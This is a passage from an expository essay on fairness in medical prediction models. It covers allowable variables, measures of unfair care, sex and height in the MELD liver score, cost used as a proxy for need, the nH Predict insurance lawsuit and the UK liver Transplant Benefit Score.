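| Age and sex | Yes | Yes |
| Diabetes and initial blood pressure | No | Yes |
| Education and private insurance | No | No |

The analyst first compares the groups as if they had the same mix of ages and sexes:

Disparity = the sum, over each combination *a* of age and sex, of [P(uncontrolled | Black, *a*) − P(uncontrolled | white, *a*)] × P(*a*)

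P(*a*) is the share of all patients with that combination. The analyst then estimates how much of the disparity would remain if doctors stepped up treatment for Black patients as often as they do for white patients of the same age, sex, diabetes status and initial blood pressure. Education and insurance help to correct for confounding, but they do not define equal treatment.

In a hypothetical example, white and Black patients have the same clinical needs, and doctors step up treatment for 70% of patients with private insurance and 40% of those without. If 80% of white patients and 50% of Black patients have private insurance, doctors step up treatment for 64% of white patients and 55% of Black patients. An analyst who considers differences due to insurance allowable finds nothing to equalise, because patients with the same insurance are treated at the same rate whatever their race. An analyst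 who doesn't would set the rate for Black patients to 64% in the counterfactual.

Leaving out an allowable variable can also do harm. Suppose instead that 10% of white patients and 30% of Black patients have diabetes, and doctors rightly step up treatment for 90% of patients with diabetes and 50% of the rest. Doctors then step up treatment for 54% of white patients and 62% of Black patients. Equalising these rates without regard to diabetes would take treatment away from Black patients who need it.

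Jackson sorts variables on several grounds. Nobody can change a patient's age, and since Black patients in the example tend to be younger, ignoring age would make the gap in blood pressure control look smaller than it is. Nobody can undo a past diagnosis of diabetes either, but a health system can give these patients better care, so Jackson leaves the effect of diabetes in the outcome gap. For treatment, Jackson appeals to a social contract under which medical decisions should depend on clinical need, not on education or wealth.

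Which differences should remain can depend on the purpose of the comparison. If an outside body ranked clinics by their patients' outcomes without adjusting for diabetes, clinics with many complicated cases would score badly and might start to avoid such patients. For such rankings, Jackson would adjust for existing illnesses.

Researchers who don't state which variables they treat as allowable still decide this when they choose a method. One common family of methods treats every variable in the example as allowable for both outcomes and treatment, while a standard decomposition from economics treats none as allowable. Path-specific fairness similarly requires researchers to list the routes by which a demographic attribute may influence a prediction. Jackson's procedure lets readers see and dispute the list of allowable variables, but two analysts with different values can both follow the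 procedure correctly and report different disparities.

### Two measures of unfair care

Analysts who agree on the list can still disagree about the size of the unfairness. Suppose everyone accepts that care may vary with need but not with social group. The economists Marc Fleurbaey and Erik Schokkaert proposed two measures for this situation in *Unfair inequalities in health and health care*. *Direct unfairness* is the variation in care that would remain if everyone had the same need. The *fairness gap* is the difference between the care a person receives and the care the same person would receive in a reference group:

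Direct unfairness compares f(own group, reference need) across people

Fairness gap = f(own group, own need) − f(reference group, own need)

Let f be the amount of care a person receives given their group and need, measured here in doctor visits a year. Suppose f is 1 + 2n in an advantaged group and 1 + n in the other group, where n is the person's need. Each group has two members, with needs of 1 and 2 in the advantaged group and 2 and 4 in the other. In both groups, one member makes three visits and the other makes five. A simple comparison of visits therefore shows no difference, although the second group's needs are twice as great. The two measures do show a difference, but its size depends on the reference.

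| Measure | Reference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct unfairness | Need of 0 | No difference |
| Direct unfairness | Need of 1 | Advantaged group gets 1 more visit |
| Direct unfairness | Need of 4 | Advantaged group gets 4 more visits |
| Fairness gap | Advantaged group | Others get 3 too few visits on average |
| Fairness gap | Other group | Advantaged people get 1.5 too many on average |

The results differ because greater need increases care more in one group than in the other. If the advantaged group made 2 + n visits instead, the difference would be one visit in every row.

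Each measure also has a weakness that the other avoids. *Inequality of opportunity in healthcare expenditures*, which applies both measures to China, explains these weaknesses through two principles. Under the *reward principle*, a measure of unfairness should not reflect legitimate variation, such as variation in need. Under the *compensation principle*, the measure should be zero only if people who are alike in the legitimate respects receive the same care.

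In the example, direct unfairness violates the compensation principle. It is zero when the reference need is zero, even though one person with a need of 2 makes five visits and the other makes three. The fairness gap violates the reward principle. When the advantaged group is the reference, the two people in the other group fall short by two and four visits, although they differ only in need.

The choice of reference can also decide which reform looks better. Suppose one reform gives everyone in the disadvantaged group an extra visit, for a total of 2 + n, and another gives them more visits as their need rises, for a total of 1 + 1.5n. At a reference need of 1, the first reform closes the gap and the second leaves a gap of half a visit. At a reference need of 4, the first leaves a gap of three visits and the second a gap of two. *Reference value sensitivity of measures of unfair health inequality*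 (2013) examines this problem with Dutch mortality data. Researchers often use the average as the reference, which is convenient, but there is no particular reason to think it is fair.

Different decisions suit different references, and a hospital planning a service for severely ill people has reason to use a high level of need. The choice of reference group depends on which group's care is closer to right. If the advantaged group gets the care that doctors recommend, the others are getting too little. But *Unequal Treatment* notes that white patients may receive some procedures they do not need, and in that case using their care as the standard would exaggerate what other patients lack. Choosing the group therefore takes medical evidence about which care helps, as well as a view about fairness. Summarising the results in a single index adds another value judgement, as *When the technical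 is also normative* (Contoyannis, Hurley and Walli-Attaei, 2022) argues about common measures of health inequality.

### Preferences shaped by past mistreatment

The Institute of Medicine's committee accepted patient preferences as a reason for differences in care only if patients fully and accurately understood their options. If a patient declines surgery because nobody explained it properly, the resulting difference in care is therefore part of the disparity. The committee found that minority patients refuse treatment somewhat more often than white patients, but the difference is generally small and does not fully explain the gaps in care.

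A harder case is a patient who fully understands the surgery but refuses it because hospitals have treated their family badly. This preference passes the committee's test, although *Unequal Treatment* lists mistrust and bad experiences among the reasons for refusal. A doctor has to respect the refusal whatever its cause, but someone measuring disparities can still decline to call the resulting difference fair, since the health service helped create it.

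A prediction model can estimate how a patient would do with treatment or whether the patient will accept it, and the difference matters. If a hospital offered surgery only to people whom a model expected to agree, past mistrust would keep some patients from being offered it.

### Income and lifestyle

A prediction may need to keep the effects of income, even though few people would defend giving richer patients better treatment for the same illness. If poverty raises a patient's risk of lung cancer, keeping that effect in a risk model directs more scans to poorer people. A model that predicts the years of life gained from screening can instead direct fewer scans to them. Coots and colleagues report concerns that such models give Black patients lower estimates because their life expectancy is shorter, which researchers attribute to conditions such as income and where people live. Poverty would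 then both shorten a patient's life and lower their priority for a scan that might lengthen it.

People disagree more about whether health differences due to lifestyle are unfair than about whether those due to income are. *A three-stage approach to measuring health inequalities and inequities* compares two definitions of unfair health differences. One counts differences due to smoking, weight and exercise as legitimate because they reflect individual preferences, while the other counts them as unfair because policy could change them. Both count differences due to income, education, race and sex as unfair, and those due to age as legitimate.

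In *A three-stage approach*, the two definitions gave almost the same amount of unfair inequality, with Gini coefficients of 0.092 and 0.086 on a scale where 0 means perfect equality. This is only weak evidence that the choice of definition is unimportant, because the recorded variables explained just 20% of the variation in health and the method counted all the unexplained variation as unfair under both definitions. Moving smoking from one list to the other could therefore make little difference.

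### Age and the fair innings argument

Both definitions accept age differences in health, but whether age should affect who receives treatment is a separate question. According to the *fair innings* argument, everyone is entitled to a normal span of life, often put at about 70 years. On this view, a health service should favour a patient of 30 over one of 75, who has already had that span, even if both would gain the same number of years. The philosopher John Harris discussed the argument in *The Value of Life* (1985), and the health economist Alan Williams defended a version of it in 1997.

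Harris countered the fair innings argument with the view that people who want to go on living all have an equal claim to do so, however long they have already lived. Other critics object that any age cut-off is arbitrary, since a patient of 69 differs little from one of 71. Williams's version avoids a sharp cut-off by giving people more weight the further they are likely to fall short of a normal healthy life. It can also favour poorer social classes, whose members die younger on average.

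That version needs a standard for a normal life, and the standard depends on which people one compares. Average life expectancy in 2016 was 62.7 years in low-income countries and 80.8 in high-income ones, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice, Inequality, and Health*. Within a country, women usually live longer than men, so the argument could give men priority over women. Williams and the economist Aki Tsuchiya later took this implication seriously, but many people would find it hard to accept.

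Age can be a reason to rank older patients higher as well as lower. The American liver score ranks patients by how likely they are to die without a transplant, and leaves out age. Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues (2026), in *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation*, found that waiting patients aged 65 and over had 3.5 times the risk of death of those aged 18 to 35. They call the omission of age unethical and want to add it, which would move older patients up the list, whereas the fair innings argument would move them down. Leaving age out avoids an open choice between these positions, but an older patient then faces a greater risk of dying than a younger patient with the same score.

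### Sex in the American liver score

The papers also disagree about how to handle sex. Jackson treats it as allowable when comparing blood pressure control, but under both definitions in *A three-stage approach*, health differences due to sex are unfair. Keeping sex as an input to the liver score, however, can make access to transplants more equal.

Since 2002 the United States has ranked most people waiting for a liver by the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), a score from 6 to 40 that doctors calculate from blood tests. One of these tests measures creatinine, which the kidney equations also use. Women have less muscle on average and so produce less creatinine, so a woman with the same creatinine level as a man usually has worse kidney function. According to Di Napoli and colleagues, the older version of the score could underestimate a woman's risk by up to 2.4 points for this reason.

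Ignoring sex therefore put women at a disadvantage. The pattern was similar in Germany, where women received transplants at 0.89 times the rate of men before the country adopted MELD and 0.77 times the rate afterwards (*Systematic Sex-Based Inequity in the MELD Score-Based Allocation System for Liver Transplantation*).

On 13 July 2023 the United States switched to MELD 3.0, which adds 1.33 points for women. It also includes albumin, a blood protein, and limits the effect of very high creatinine. When albumin is normal, creatinine contributes 11.14 × ln(creatinine) to the score, so the 1.33 points for women have the same effect as a creatinine level about 13% higher, for example 1.7 instead of 1.5.

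A switch test would flag MELD 3.0 because it gives women extra points. Those points correct an error in how the score measures need, whereas the race term in the kidney equations delayed care for Black patients. The form that hospitals complete reflects this medical purpose by asking for "sex for the purposes of adult MELD calculation", and staff can enter female for a transgender woman who takes feminising hormones (Plasencia, 2025, *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report*).

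Plasencia compared candidates aged 12 and over in the years before the change with those in the years after it. The table gives rates per 100 person-years on the waiting list.

| | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 78.7 | 112.0 | 92.4 | 108.9 |
| Deaths or removals as too ill | 19.5 | 20.6 | 16.9 | 17.2 |

Women's transplant rate rose from clearly below men's to about the same level. A larger supply of livers probably explains part of the rise in both sexes. In the *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report*, Kwong, Lake and colleagues link the growing use of livers from donors whose hearts had stopped to machines that preserve organs better. They report that the rates were still close in 2024, at 108.8 for women and 111.8 for men.

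Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, compared the change for women with the change for men among 60,159 candidates to separate the policy's effect from the general rise. When the new score took effect, women's odds of a transplant improved by 36% relative to men's. This gain had shrunk to 18% after three months and, by the model's estimate, had disappeared by September 2024.

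The evidence on deaths is less encouraging. Neither change in Plasencia's death rates was statistically significant, and women's rate remained significantly higher than men's. An analysis from UPMC, a hospital group in Pittsburgh, found that 90-day survival on the list rose from 91.5% to 92.1% for women and fell from 93.6% to 93.2% for men. Di Napoli and colleagues found that 180-day survival fell for both sexes, from 92.9% to 92.3% for women and from 93.9% to 92.8% for men, and concluded that MELD 3.0 had failed to close the gap. Their figures show the gap shrinking from about one percentage point to half a point, but only because men's survival fell more than women's.

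Much of the remaining difference seems to involve body size, since a large donor liver may not fit a small person. In the year after the change, Plasencia counted 88.5 transplants per 100 person-years among candidates 150 centimetres or shorter and 117.6 among those 176 centimetres or taller. When Tanaka and colleagues adjusted for height, the overall difference in transplant rates between women and men disappeared.

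If height counts as an allowable difference, because surgeons can't safely use a liver that doesn't fit, the adjusted figures show no unfairness in access. If it doesn't, they show where the unfairness comes from. Jackson's point about diabetes applies here too, since the people who write the rules can respond to a patient's height even though nobody can change it. Di Napoli and colleagues cite research suggesting that one or two extra points for the shortest 8% of women would reduce deaths on the waiting list. MELD 3.0 adds points for sex but not for height because its developers judged the effect of sex to be larger and more consistent. As a result, a tall woman receives the same 1.33 points as a short one, and a short man receives none, though he may have just as much trouble finding a liver that fits.

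## What patients, physicians, insurers and policymakers want predicted

Doctors, hospital managers and insurers all describe patients as "high risk", but they may mean different things. When a 74-year-old woman leaves hospital after treatment for heart failure, her doctor may mean that she could die within a year, the clinic's manager that she may miss her next appointment, and her insurer that her care will be expensive. She can be at high risk in one sense and low risk in another. If she is likely to die within weeks, for instance, her care next year will probably cost little.

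The table gives one typical decision for each stakeholder in her case. The last column lists what each stakeholder would assume is the same for everyone, or for the same patient under different treatments.

| Stakeholder | Decision faced | Outcome wanted | Conditions held equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | Whether to have a heart operation | Survival and independence with and without the operation | Her health and home life; only the operation changes |
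| Physician | Whether to continue life support if she becomes critically ill | Survival and recovery if treatment continues | Treatment continues for the same period in all similar patients |
| Hospital administrator | Whether to double-book her next appointment | Whether she will attend | None; transport and reminders stay as they are |
| Insurer | How much money to set aside for her care | Cost of her care next year | None; care and prices follow current patterns |
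| Policymaker | Which districts should get more community nurses | Deaths and hospital stays that better care would prevent | Access to care is the same in every district |

The administrator and the insurer want to know what will happen if nothing changes, so a model built on past records may suit them. The patient, the physician and the policymaker want to know what would happen under care that patients may not have received. A hospital that used one risk score for all five decisions would get wrong answers for some of them, however accurate the score was.

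### Polar and non-polar decisions

People also differ in whether they want the prediction to be accurate. In a *polar decision*, the person assessed benefits from a particular prediction, whether or not it is accurate. A patient competing for a scarce intensive care bed benefits from a high estimate of need, and a parent whom a hospital is screening for child abuse benefits from a low estimate of risk. In a non-polar decision, such as whether to take a statin, patient and physician both want the most accurate estimate, because an error in either direction could lead to the wrong treatment. The Greenwall Foundation's *A Rubric for Algorithmic Fairness for Predictive Analytics in Healthcare*, which summarises a project at Tufts Medical Center, also distinguishes allocating scarce resources from decisions that patients and physicians share.

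The distinction affects which fairness checks make sense. Lung cancer screening is non-polar, since a scan does more harm than good for someone at low enough risk. With the usual 2% threshold, the risk model that Coots and colleagues examined misses 44% of Hispanic people with lung cancer, 28% of Asian, 13% of white and 10% of Black people. Lowering or raising each group's miss rate to about 15% would require thresholds of 1.1% for Hispanic people, 1.3% for Asian, 2.1% for white and 2.3% for Black people. If the risk estimates are right, these thresholds, like equal screening rates, would lead to needless scans for some people and missed scans for others.

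When patients compete for places in a programme, equal error rates across groups can conflict with an equal likelihood that selected patients need help. Suppose a programme serves two groups of 100 people each, and 20 people in the first group and 40 in the second need help. A model finds 75% of the people who need help in each group and wrongly selects 25% of the rest. It selects 35 people in the first group, of whom 15 (43%) need help, and 45 in the second, of whom 30 (67%) do. The error rates are equal, but a selected person in the second group is more likely to need help. Changing the model to equalise that likelihood would make the error rates unequal. When groups differ in the proportion of people who need help, only a perfect model could meet both conditions.

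Developers can respond to such conflicts by leaving race and close substitutes for it out of the model, which aims to treat individuals alike whatever their group. They can also use the most accurate model and then adjust who gets the places, to narrow the gap between groups. They have less reason to do either in a non-polar decision. If race helps to predict an outcome and nothing else in the data captures the difference, leaving it out makes the estimates worse, often most for minorities.

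A decision can be polar for one party only. For example, one calculator estimates the chance that a pregnant woman who has had a caesarean section will give birth vaginally if she tries. A vaginal birth would usually mean a shorter recovery and a lower risk of infection and bleeding than another caesarean. If the woman is undecided, she and her doctor both want an accurate estimate. But if she has decided to try, and her doctor supports this only for women whose estimate is above some cut-off, she does better with a high estimate, while the doctor still wants an accurate one.

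The original calculator included race and ethnicity, and gave white women higher estimates than Black or Hispanic women. Critics suspected that doctors therefore advised these groups differently. Coots and colleagues treat the calculator as an aid to shared decisions and warn that equal recommendation rates could steer some women towards the wrong type of birth. Their argument is good if doctors use the estimate as advice, but a woman whose doctor uses it to refuse her request has a claim to fair treatment as well as to an accurate estimate. The developers have since produced a version without race that is about as accurate overall, but they did not report its accuracy in each group.

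### Cost as a stand-in for need

The best-known case of a label that failed to match its target comes from American programmes that give extra help to patients with complex health needs. Places are limited, so the decision is polar. Many programmes chose patients with a commercial algorithm that predicted the cost of their care, on the assumption that people who need more care cost more. Using cost as a stand-in for need is an example of proxy bias.

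In a 2019 paper in *Science*, Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues compared the algorithm's scores with the later health and costs of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large teaching hospital. The hospital automatically considered patients in the top 3% of scores for its programme. The algorithm predicted costs about equally well for both groups, but Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. At the cut-off, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. The health system had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse access to care.

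The researchers simulated a series of swaps to estimate how many places Black patients had lost as a result. They replaced healthier white patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, and stopped when the patients on either side were equally ill. The Black share of patients flagged for extra help rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That increase is larger than a new label alone would produce, because the swaps used patients' actual illnesses, which no model can predict perfectly. In the team's own models, Black patients made up 14.1% of the top group when the model predicted total costs and 26.7% when it predicted active chronic conditions. The team then worked with the algorithm's maker on a label that combined health with cost. In the maker's national data, this label removed 84% of the excess illness among Black patients relative to white patients with the same score.

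Since then, researchers have tried to define when a label misleads in this way. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, start with the best possible prediction of the label for each group. The label is biased if people from different groups who have the same prediction differ, on average, in the outcome that matters:

E[Y | predicted label, group *a*] ≠ E[Y | predicted label, group *b*]

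Y is the true outcome of interest, such as how ill the patient is. By this definition, a model can become less fair as it gets better at predicting its label, such as spending. Suppose that severely ill patients in two groups of equal size have the same needs, but past spending averaged $10,000 in one group and $7,000 in the other. A model that can't tell the groups apart predicts $8,500 for all these patients and ranks them equally. If developers add group membership, the model correctly predicts $10,000 and $7,000, and ranks the first group higher although its patients are no sicker. Mhasawade and colleagues warn that fitting a separate model for each group can have the same effect.

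Testing the model against cost would not reveal the bias, because the model predicts cost accurately. One way to find the bias is to check the scores against a second label that reflects need equally well in both groups, as Obermeyer's team did with chronic conditions. But a condition counts only if a doctor has diagnosed it, and the blood tests in UK Biobank showed how many people with diabetes or kidney disease are undiagnosed. If the sicker group also goes undiagnosed more often, the second label will understate the bias.

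A label can also be misleading if it covers only part of the outcome. The Framingham Risk Score, an early tool for deciding who should take statins, predicted coronary heart disease reasonably well for Black people. But it left out heart failure, which Coots and colleagues report was more common among Black people than in other groups. The score therefore missed more of the overall heart risk for Black patients than for others. Researchers later added heart failure and stroke to the predicted outcome.

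The sickest patients are not always those who would benefit most from extra help. Even with a better measure of illness, a programme's designers would still have to choose which group to target, and either choice could be reasonable.

### Predicted length of care after hospital

An insurer can use a prediction to plan a patient's care or to limit what it pays for. A lawsuit in Minnesota concerns whether UnitedHealth used a program called nH Predict for the first purpose or the second. UnitedHealth is the largest provider of Medicare Advantage, private insurance plans that deliver Medicare benefits. Its subsidiary naviHealth uses the program for patients who leave hospital for a skilled nursing facility, where they receive daily nursing or rehabilitation. The program compares each patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't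 New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (Potter, 2026).

UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as a planning tool that estimates how long a patient will stay, how well they will recover and how much help they will need afterwards. Care coordinators, who are mostly nurses and therapists, use the estimates to arrange care at home and to help set dates for checking whether the patient still qualifies for cover. They can approve further cover, but only a physician can deny it. The company says its physicians apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on nH Predict.

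The patients and families who are suing give a different account. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew the program had a 90% error rate but used it to override patients' own doctors. The lead case concerns Gene Lokken, who broke his leg and ankle in 2022, at 91. Potter writes that UnitedHealth's insurance arm paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and that Lokken's family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died.

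The 90% figure is the share of appealed denials that were overturned, not the share of all denials that were wrong. According to the complaint, about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. At those rates, patients would appeal 20 of every 10,000 denials and win 18, and how many of the other 9,980 were wrong would be unknown. People with strong cases may also be more likely to appeal. Potter reports that Medicare Advantage insurers denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval in 2023, and that patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. These figures cover every Medicare Advantage insurer and many kinds of care, so they can't show how well nH Predict works, but they suggest that many wrong denials go unchallenged.

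naviHealth's staff were expected in 2023 to keep patients' stays within 1% of the predicted length, according to internal documents that the news outlet STAT obtained and Potter cites. Those who missed this target risked discipline. According to Healthcare Dive, STAT also found that the company pressed employees to deny payment for rehabilitation beyond the predicted date, and UnitedHealth replied that it bases decisions on Medicare's criteria and the terms of the plan. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. Because UnitedHealth introduced the reviewers and the program together, the rise does not show how much the program contributed.

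Even if UnitedHealth's account is right, nH Predict estimates something other than whether a patient qualifies for coverage. Medicare covers a stay if the patient needs daily skilled care that, as a practical matter, only a nursing facility can provide. nH Predict uses earlier patients' stays to estimate how long a stay will last, and some of those patients may have left because their insurers stopped paying. Even if no physician relies on the estimate, a low one could lead a coordinator to schedule a review early, and the patient could then lose coverage early.

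The lawsuit may never test the predictions. In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them. Two contract claims remain, and they depend on whether UnitedHealth broke a written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota ordered the company to hand over documents about the program's design and purpose, including whether it was meant to replace physicians' decisions (*Order*, 2026). The court let the company withhold the source code and data, and postponed deciding whether nH Predict determines coverage.

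No trial has taken place. Elkins (2026), in *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask to sue on behalf of all affected members, and scheduled the trial for no earlier than about 6 December 2027. These dates may change, because on 1 September the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota asked both sides to propose new deadlines (*Minute Entry*, 2026). The court also let UnitedHealth amend its defence. The plaintiffs argue that members overpaid for a review process they did not get (*Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion*, 2026). UnitedHealth wants to reply with the filed-rate doctrine, which generally prevents customers from suing over prices filed with a regulator.

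### Paying insurers for past care or appropriate care

Governments that pay private insurers to cover patients also have to choose what to predict. Medicare pays Medicare Advantage plans more for members whom it expects to cost more, given their age, sex and diagnoses. Officials have usually estimated these costs from past spending in traditional Medicare. The resulting payments protect plans from losing money on sick members, but they also reflect past gaps in care.

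In the earlier example, severely ill patients in two groups needed the same care, but past spending was $10,000 in one group and $7,000 in the other. Suppose appropriate care costs $10,000 and the payment formula uses facts that distinguish the groups, such as where people live. A plan would receive $7,000 for a patient in the second group and lose $3,000 by providing appropriate care, so it would have a reason to keep care at the old level or avoid enrolling such patients.

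If officials based payments on appropriate care instead, the plan would receive $10,000 for each patient. It could afford to treat the second group properly, but it could also go on spending $7,000 on each of them and keep the difference, so the higher payment helps patients only if someone checks what care they receive. It also costs more. If the budget were fixed and the groups were the same size, the plan would get $8,500 per patient, which is $1,500 less than appropriate care costs. Someone also has to decide what care is appropriate, which can't be read from spending records.

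These predictions are polar for the insurer but not for the patient. A plan gains from a high estimate of a member's costs, so it has a reason to record as many diagnoses as it can. The member may never see the estimate. With the caesarean calculator, only the patient had a reason to want a high number.

### Missed appointments and overbooking

Hospital administrators often predict which patients will miss an appointment so they can book two people into the same slot. Suppose 30% of patients from a district with poor buses miss their appointments, compared with 10% of other patients. If the clinic books two people from the district together, both will turn up 49% of the time and neither will turn up 9% of the time. For two other patients, the figures are 81% and 1%. A manager who wants to avoid crowded waiting rooms will double-book patients from the district.

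Even a perfectly accurate prediction can lead to an unfair result. The clinic will double-book a woman from the district who has never missed an appointment, and 70% of the time the other patient will turn up too. She waits longer because her neighbours often miss appointments. If the long waits discourage people from coming, the district's attendance will get worse, and the clinic will double-book patients from there even more.

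The manager is predicting attendance under current conditions. The patient might prefer the clinic to predict whether she would attend if it sent a car or offered an evening appointment. Suppose free transport would cut missed appointments in the district from 30% to 12%. The clinic could then double-book much less, though it would have to pay for the transport. The clinic can't tell from ordinary attendance records who would benefit from transport, since someone who misses appointments because of shift work may need a different time instead. It could find out by offering transport to a random selection of patients.

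Whether patients want a high or low estimate also depends on how it is used. A patient benefits from a low estimated risk of missing appointments if the clinic double-books high-risk patients, but from a high one if the clinic offers them free transport.

### Survival when doctors may stop treatment

In intensive care, a prediction can influence whether a patient lives. When a patient is in a coma after a cardiac arrest, doctors and relatives may stop life support because recovery seems unlikely. Because the death is recorded in the same way as one that treatment failed to prevent, a model trained on these records partly predicts when doctors and relatives will stop life support.

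Suppose 1,000 patients on life support have similar early test results. Doctors stop life support for 600, who all die, and continue it for 400, of whom 100 survive. The recorded survival rate is 10%, but these numbers don't determine what the rate would have been if doctors had continued life support for everyone. It would have been 25% if the 600 had the same chances as the other 400, or 13% if the 600 were sicker and only 5% of them would have survived.

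A family deciding whether to continue treatment needs the 13% or 25% figure, not the 10%. If a doctor gives them the lower figure and they agree to stop, the patient's death will seem to confirm the estimate. The error could also be larger for some patients than for others. If one hospital stops treatment sooner than others, a model trained on records from all of them may give estimates that are too low for the kinds of patients that hospital usually sees.

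The better target is survival if treatment continues for a stated period. Developers can estimate it by weighting, but only if the records show why doctors stopped treatment and include similar patients whose treatment continued. Survival may also be the wrong outcome, since some patients would not want to live with severe brain damage. The old target, which includes deaths that follow decisions to stop treatment, is still useful for planning how many beds the unit will need.

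The decision is non-polar as long as the family and the doctor both want to know what more treatment could achieve. It can become polar if another patient is waiting for the bed. Overestimates are also easier to notice than underestimates. If the estimate is too high, everyone can see that the patient has not recovered despite weeks of treatment, but if it is too low, the patient dies and nobody learns that it was wrong.

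### Disagreements about facts, targets and errors

People can object to the same prediction for different reasons, and a remedy for one objection may not address another. Some of the dispute over nH Predict is factual. Documents and testimony can settle, for example, whether physicians relied on the program when they denied cover. A clinical trial or better records could settle other factual disputes, such as how many coma patients would survive with longer treatment.

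More data will not settle a disagreement about what to predict, so someone with the authority to choose the target has to do so. Under Medicare's rules, cover for nursing care depends on whether the patient needs daily skilled care, not on how long similar patients stayed. Programmes for complex patients have no such rule for deciding whether to choose the sickest people or those they can help most. Surgeons and patients face the same question about donated livers.

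People who agree on the facts and the target can still disagree about who should bear the errors. Suppose both sides accept that a patient has a 40% chance of still needing skilled care, and that another week in the facility costs $3,000. If the insurer pays and the patient did not need the care, it wastes C, the $3,000. If it stops paying and the patient did need the care, the mistake costs H. With *p* as the chance that the patient needs care, stopping costs less on average if

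*p* < C ÷ (C + H)

If a wrongful refusal does the patient harm worth $27,000, cover should stop only when the chance of need is below 10%, so this patient should stay. But if few patients appeal, a wrongful refusal may cost the insurer only $1,000 on average. An insurer counting only its own losses would then stop paying whenever the chance of need was below 75%, and this patient would have to leave.

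A more accurate model would put fewer patients between 10% and 75%, but its accuracy would not determine which threshold to use. The insurer's threshold would move towards the patient's if wrongful refusals cost it more, for example if it had to pay for care during an appeal and compensate patients who won. An independent review of every refusal would also help people too ill to appeal.

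## Liver transplants in the UK: choosing between need, utility and benefit

Anyone who allocates donated livers has to choose between the sickest patients and those a transplant would help most. Since 2018 the UK has ranked most adults by how much longer they would live with a transplant than without one, which requires predicting each patient's survival in both cases. Complaints that the ranking puts younger people at a disadvantage contributed to a formal review in 2025, in which patients and the public could comment on the scheme's goals. NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs the scheme, counted 781 people on the waiting list at the end of March 2025.

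### How the scheme chooses a patient

Before the National Liver Offering Scheme began on 20 March 2018, each transplant centre had first claim on livers from its own area, and its doctors generally chose the patient in greatest need. The scheme replaced this with a single national list for livers from donors who die of a brain injury while their hearts are beating. Livers from donors whose hearts have stopped still go to a nearby centre, which picks the recipient. These livers are about twice as likely to fail after a transplant, according to NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

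Some patients, such as people whose livers have suddenly failed and people who need several organs, come first whatever their score. If none of them takes the liver, a computer chooses at random between two lists. Nine times out of ten, it picks the list of adults with chronic liver disease or hepatocellular carcinoma, the main type of liver cancer, and ranks them by the Transplant Benefit Score. Otherwise, it picks the list of patients with less common reasons for a transplant, such as unbearable itching, and ranks them by waiting time.

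The score combines 16 facts about the patient, including age and blood test results, with six about the donor, so it changes with each liver:

Score = E[min(T¹, 5 years)] − E[min(T⁰, 5 years)]

T¹ is how long the patient would live with this liver, T⁰ is how long they would live without a transplant, and E is the average for patients like them. Survival beyond five years counts as five years. The result is in days, with a maximum of about 1,826.

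The British Liver Trust, a patient charity, describes the score more simply, as the difference in a patient's chance of being alive in five years with and without a transplant. The two versions can rank patients differently. For example, without a transplant, one patient might die after one year and another after four. If a transplant would keep both alive for five years, the charity's version gives them the same score, although over those five years the first gains four years of life and the second gains one.

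Predicting how long someone would live without a transplant is especially difficult because most people on the list eventually receive one, so no one can observe how long they would have lived otherwise.

The score decides only a minority of liver transplants. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review* reports 6,623 liver transplants between March 2018 and September 2025. In 2,389 of them, a little over a third, the liver had been offered to a named patient from the list ranked by score.

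### Three goals for one liver

The scheme's designers considered three goals. Allocating by *need* gives the liver to the patient who would die soonest without it. Allocating by *utility* gives it to the patient who would live longest with it. Allocating by *benefit* gives it to the patient whose life it would extend the most.

The goals can pick three different people. The table shows how many days three invented patients would live within the next five years.

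| Patient | Without a transplant | With a transplant | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| B | 900 | 1,700 | 800 |
| C | 500 | 1,600 | 1,100 |

The liver goes to A under need, B under utility and C under benefit. The main argument for benefit is that giving a single available liver to C produces the most days of life across all three patients, 2,700 in total, compared with 2,600 if A receives it and 2,400 if B does. The main argument against it is that A, the sickest, would then probably die within seven months.

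The example also leaves out later donors. If another liver were likely to arrive in 300 days, giving the first to A and the second to C might save both, because C, unlike A, can wait that long. Comparing the goals properly therefore requires following a whole waiting list over time.

*Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, by Allen, Taylor and colleagues, describes how the scheme's developers compared need, utility and benefit. They built one model of survival on the waiting list and another of survival after a transplant. They then used a separate set of patients to simulate who would have received livers under the first model alone (need), the second alone (utility) and the two combined (benefit). They judged the results by deaths on the waiting list and total years of life, and benefit performed best.

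Much of the ethical choice came before the simulation. The working group that began in November 2013 had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. Those criteria favour a method that accounts for survival both with and without a transplant. They give no weight to how ill people feel while they wait, or how long they wait if they survive. A group asked to equalise waiting times could have run the same simulation and recommended a different system.

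The British Liver Trust also points out that most national schemes allocate by need, which is easy to understand, and that doctors can predict who is likely to die without a transplant. Predicting survival after a transplant is harder, which weakens the case for utility. Benefit requires both predictions, and the charity calls it the hardest goal to check.

### Why older patients score higher

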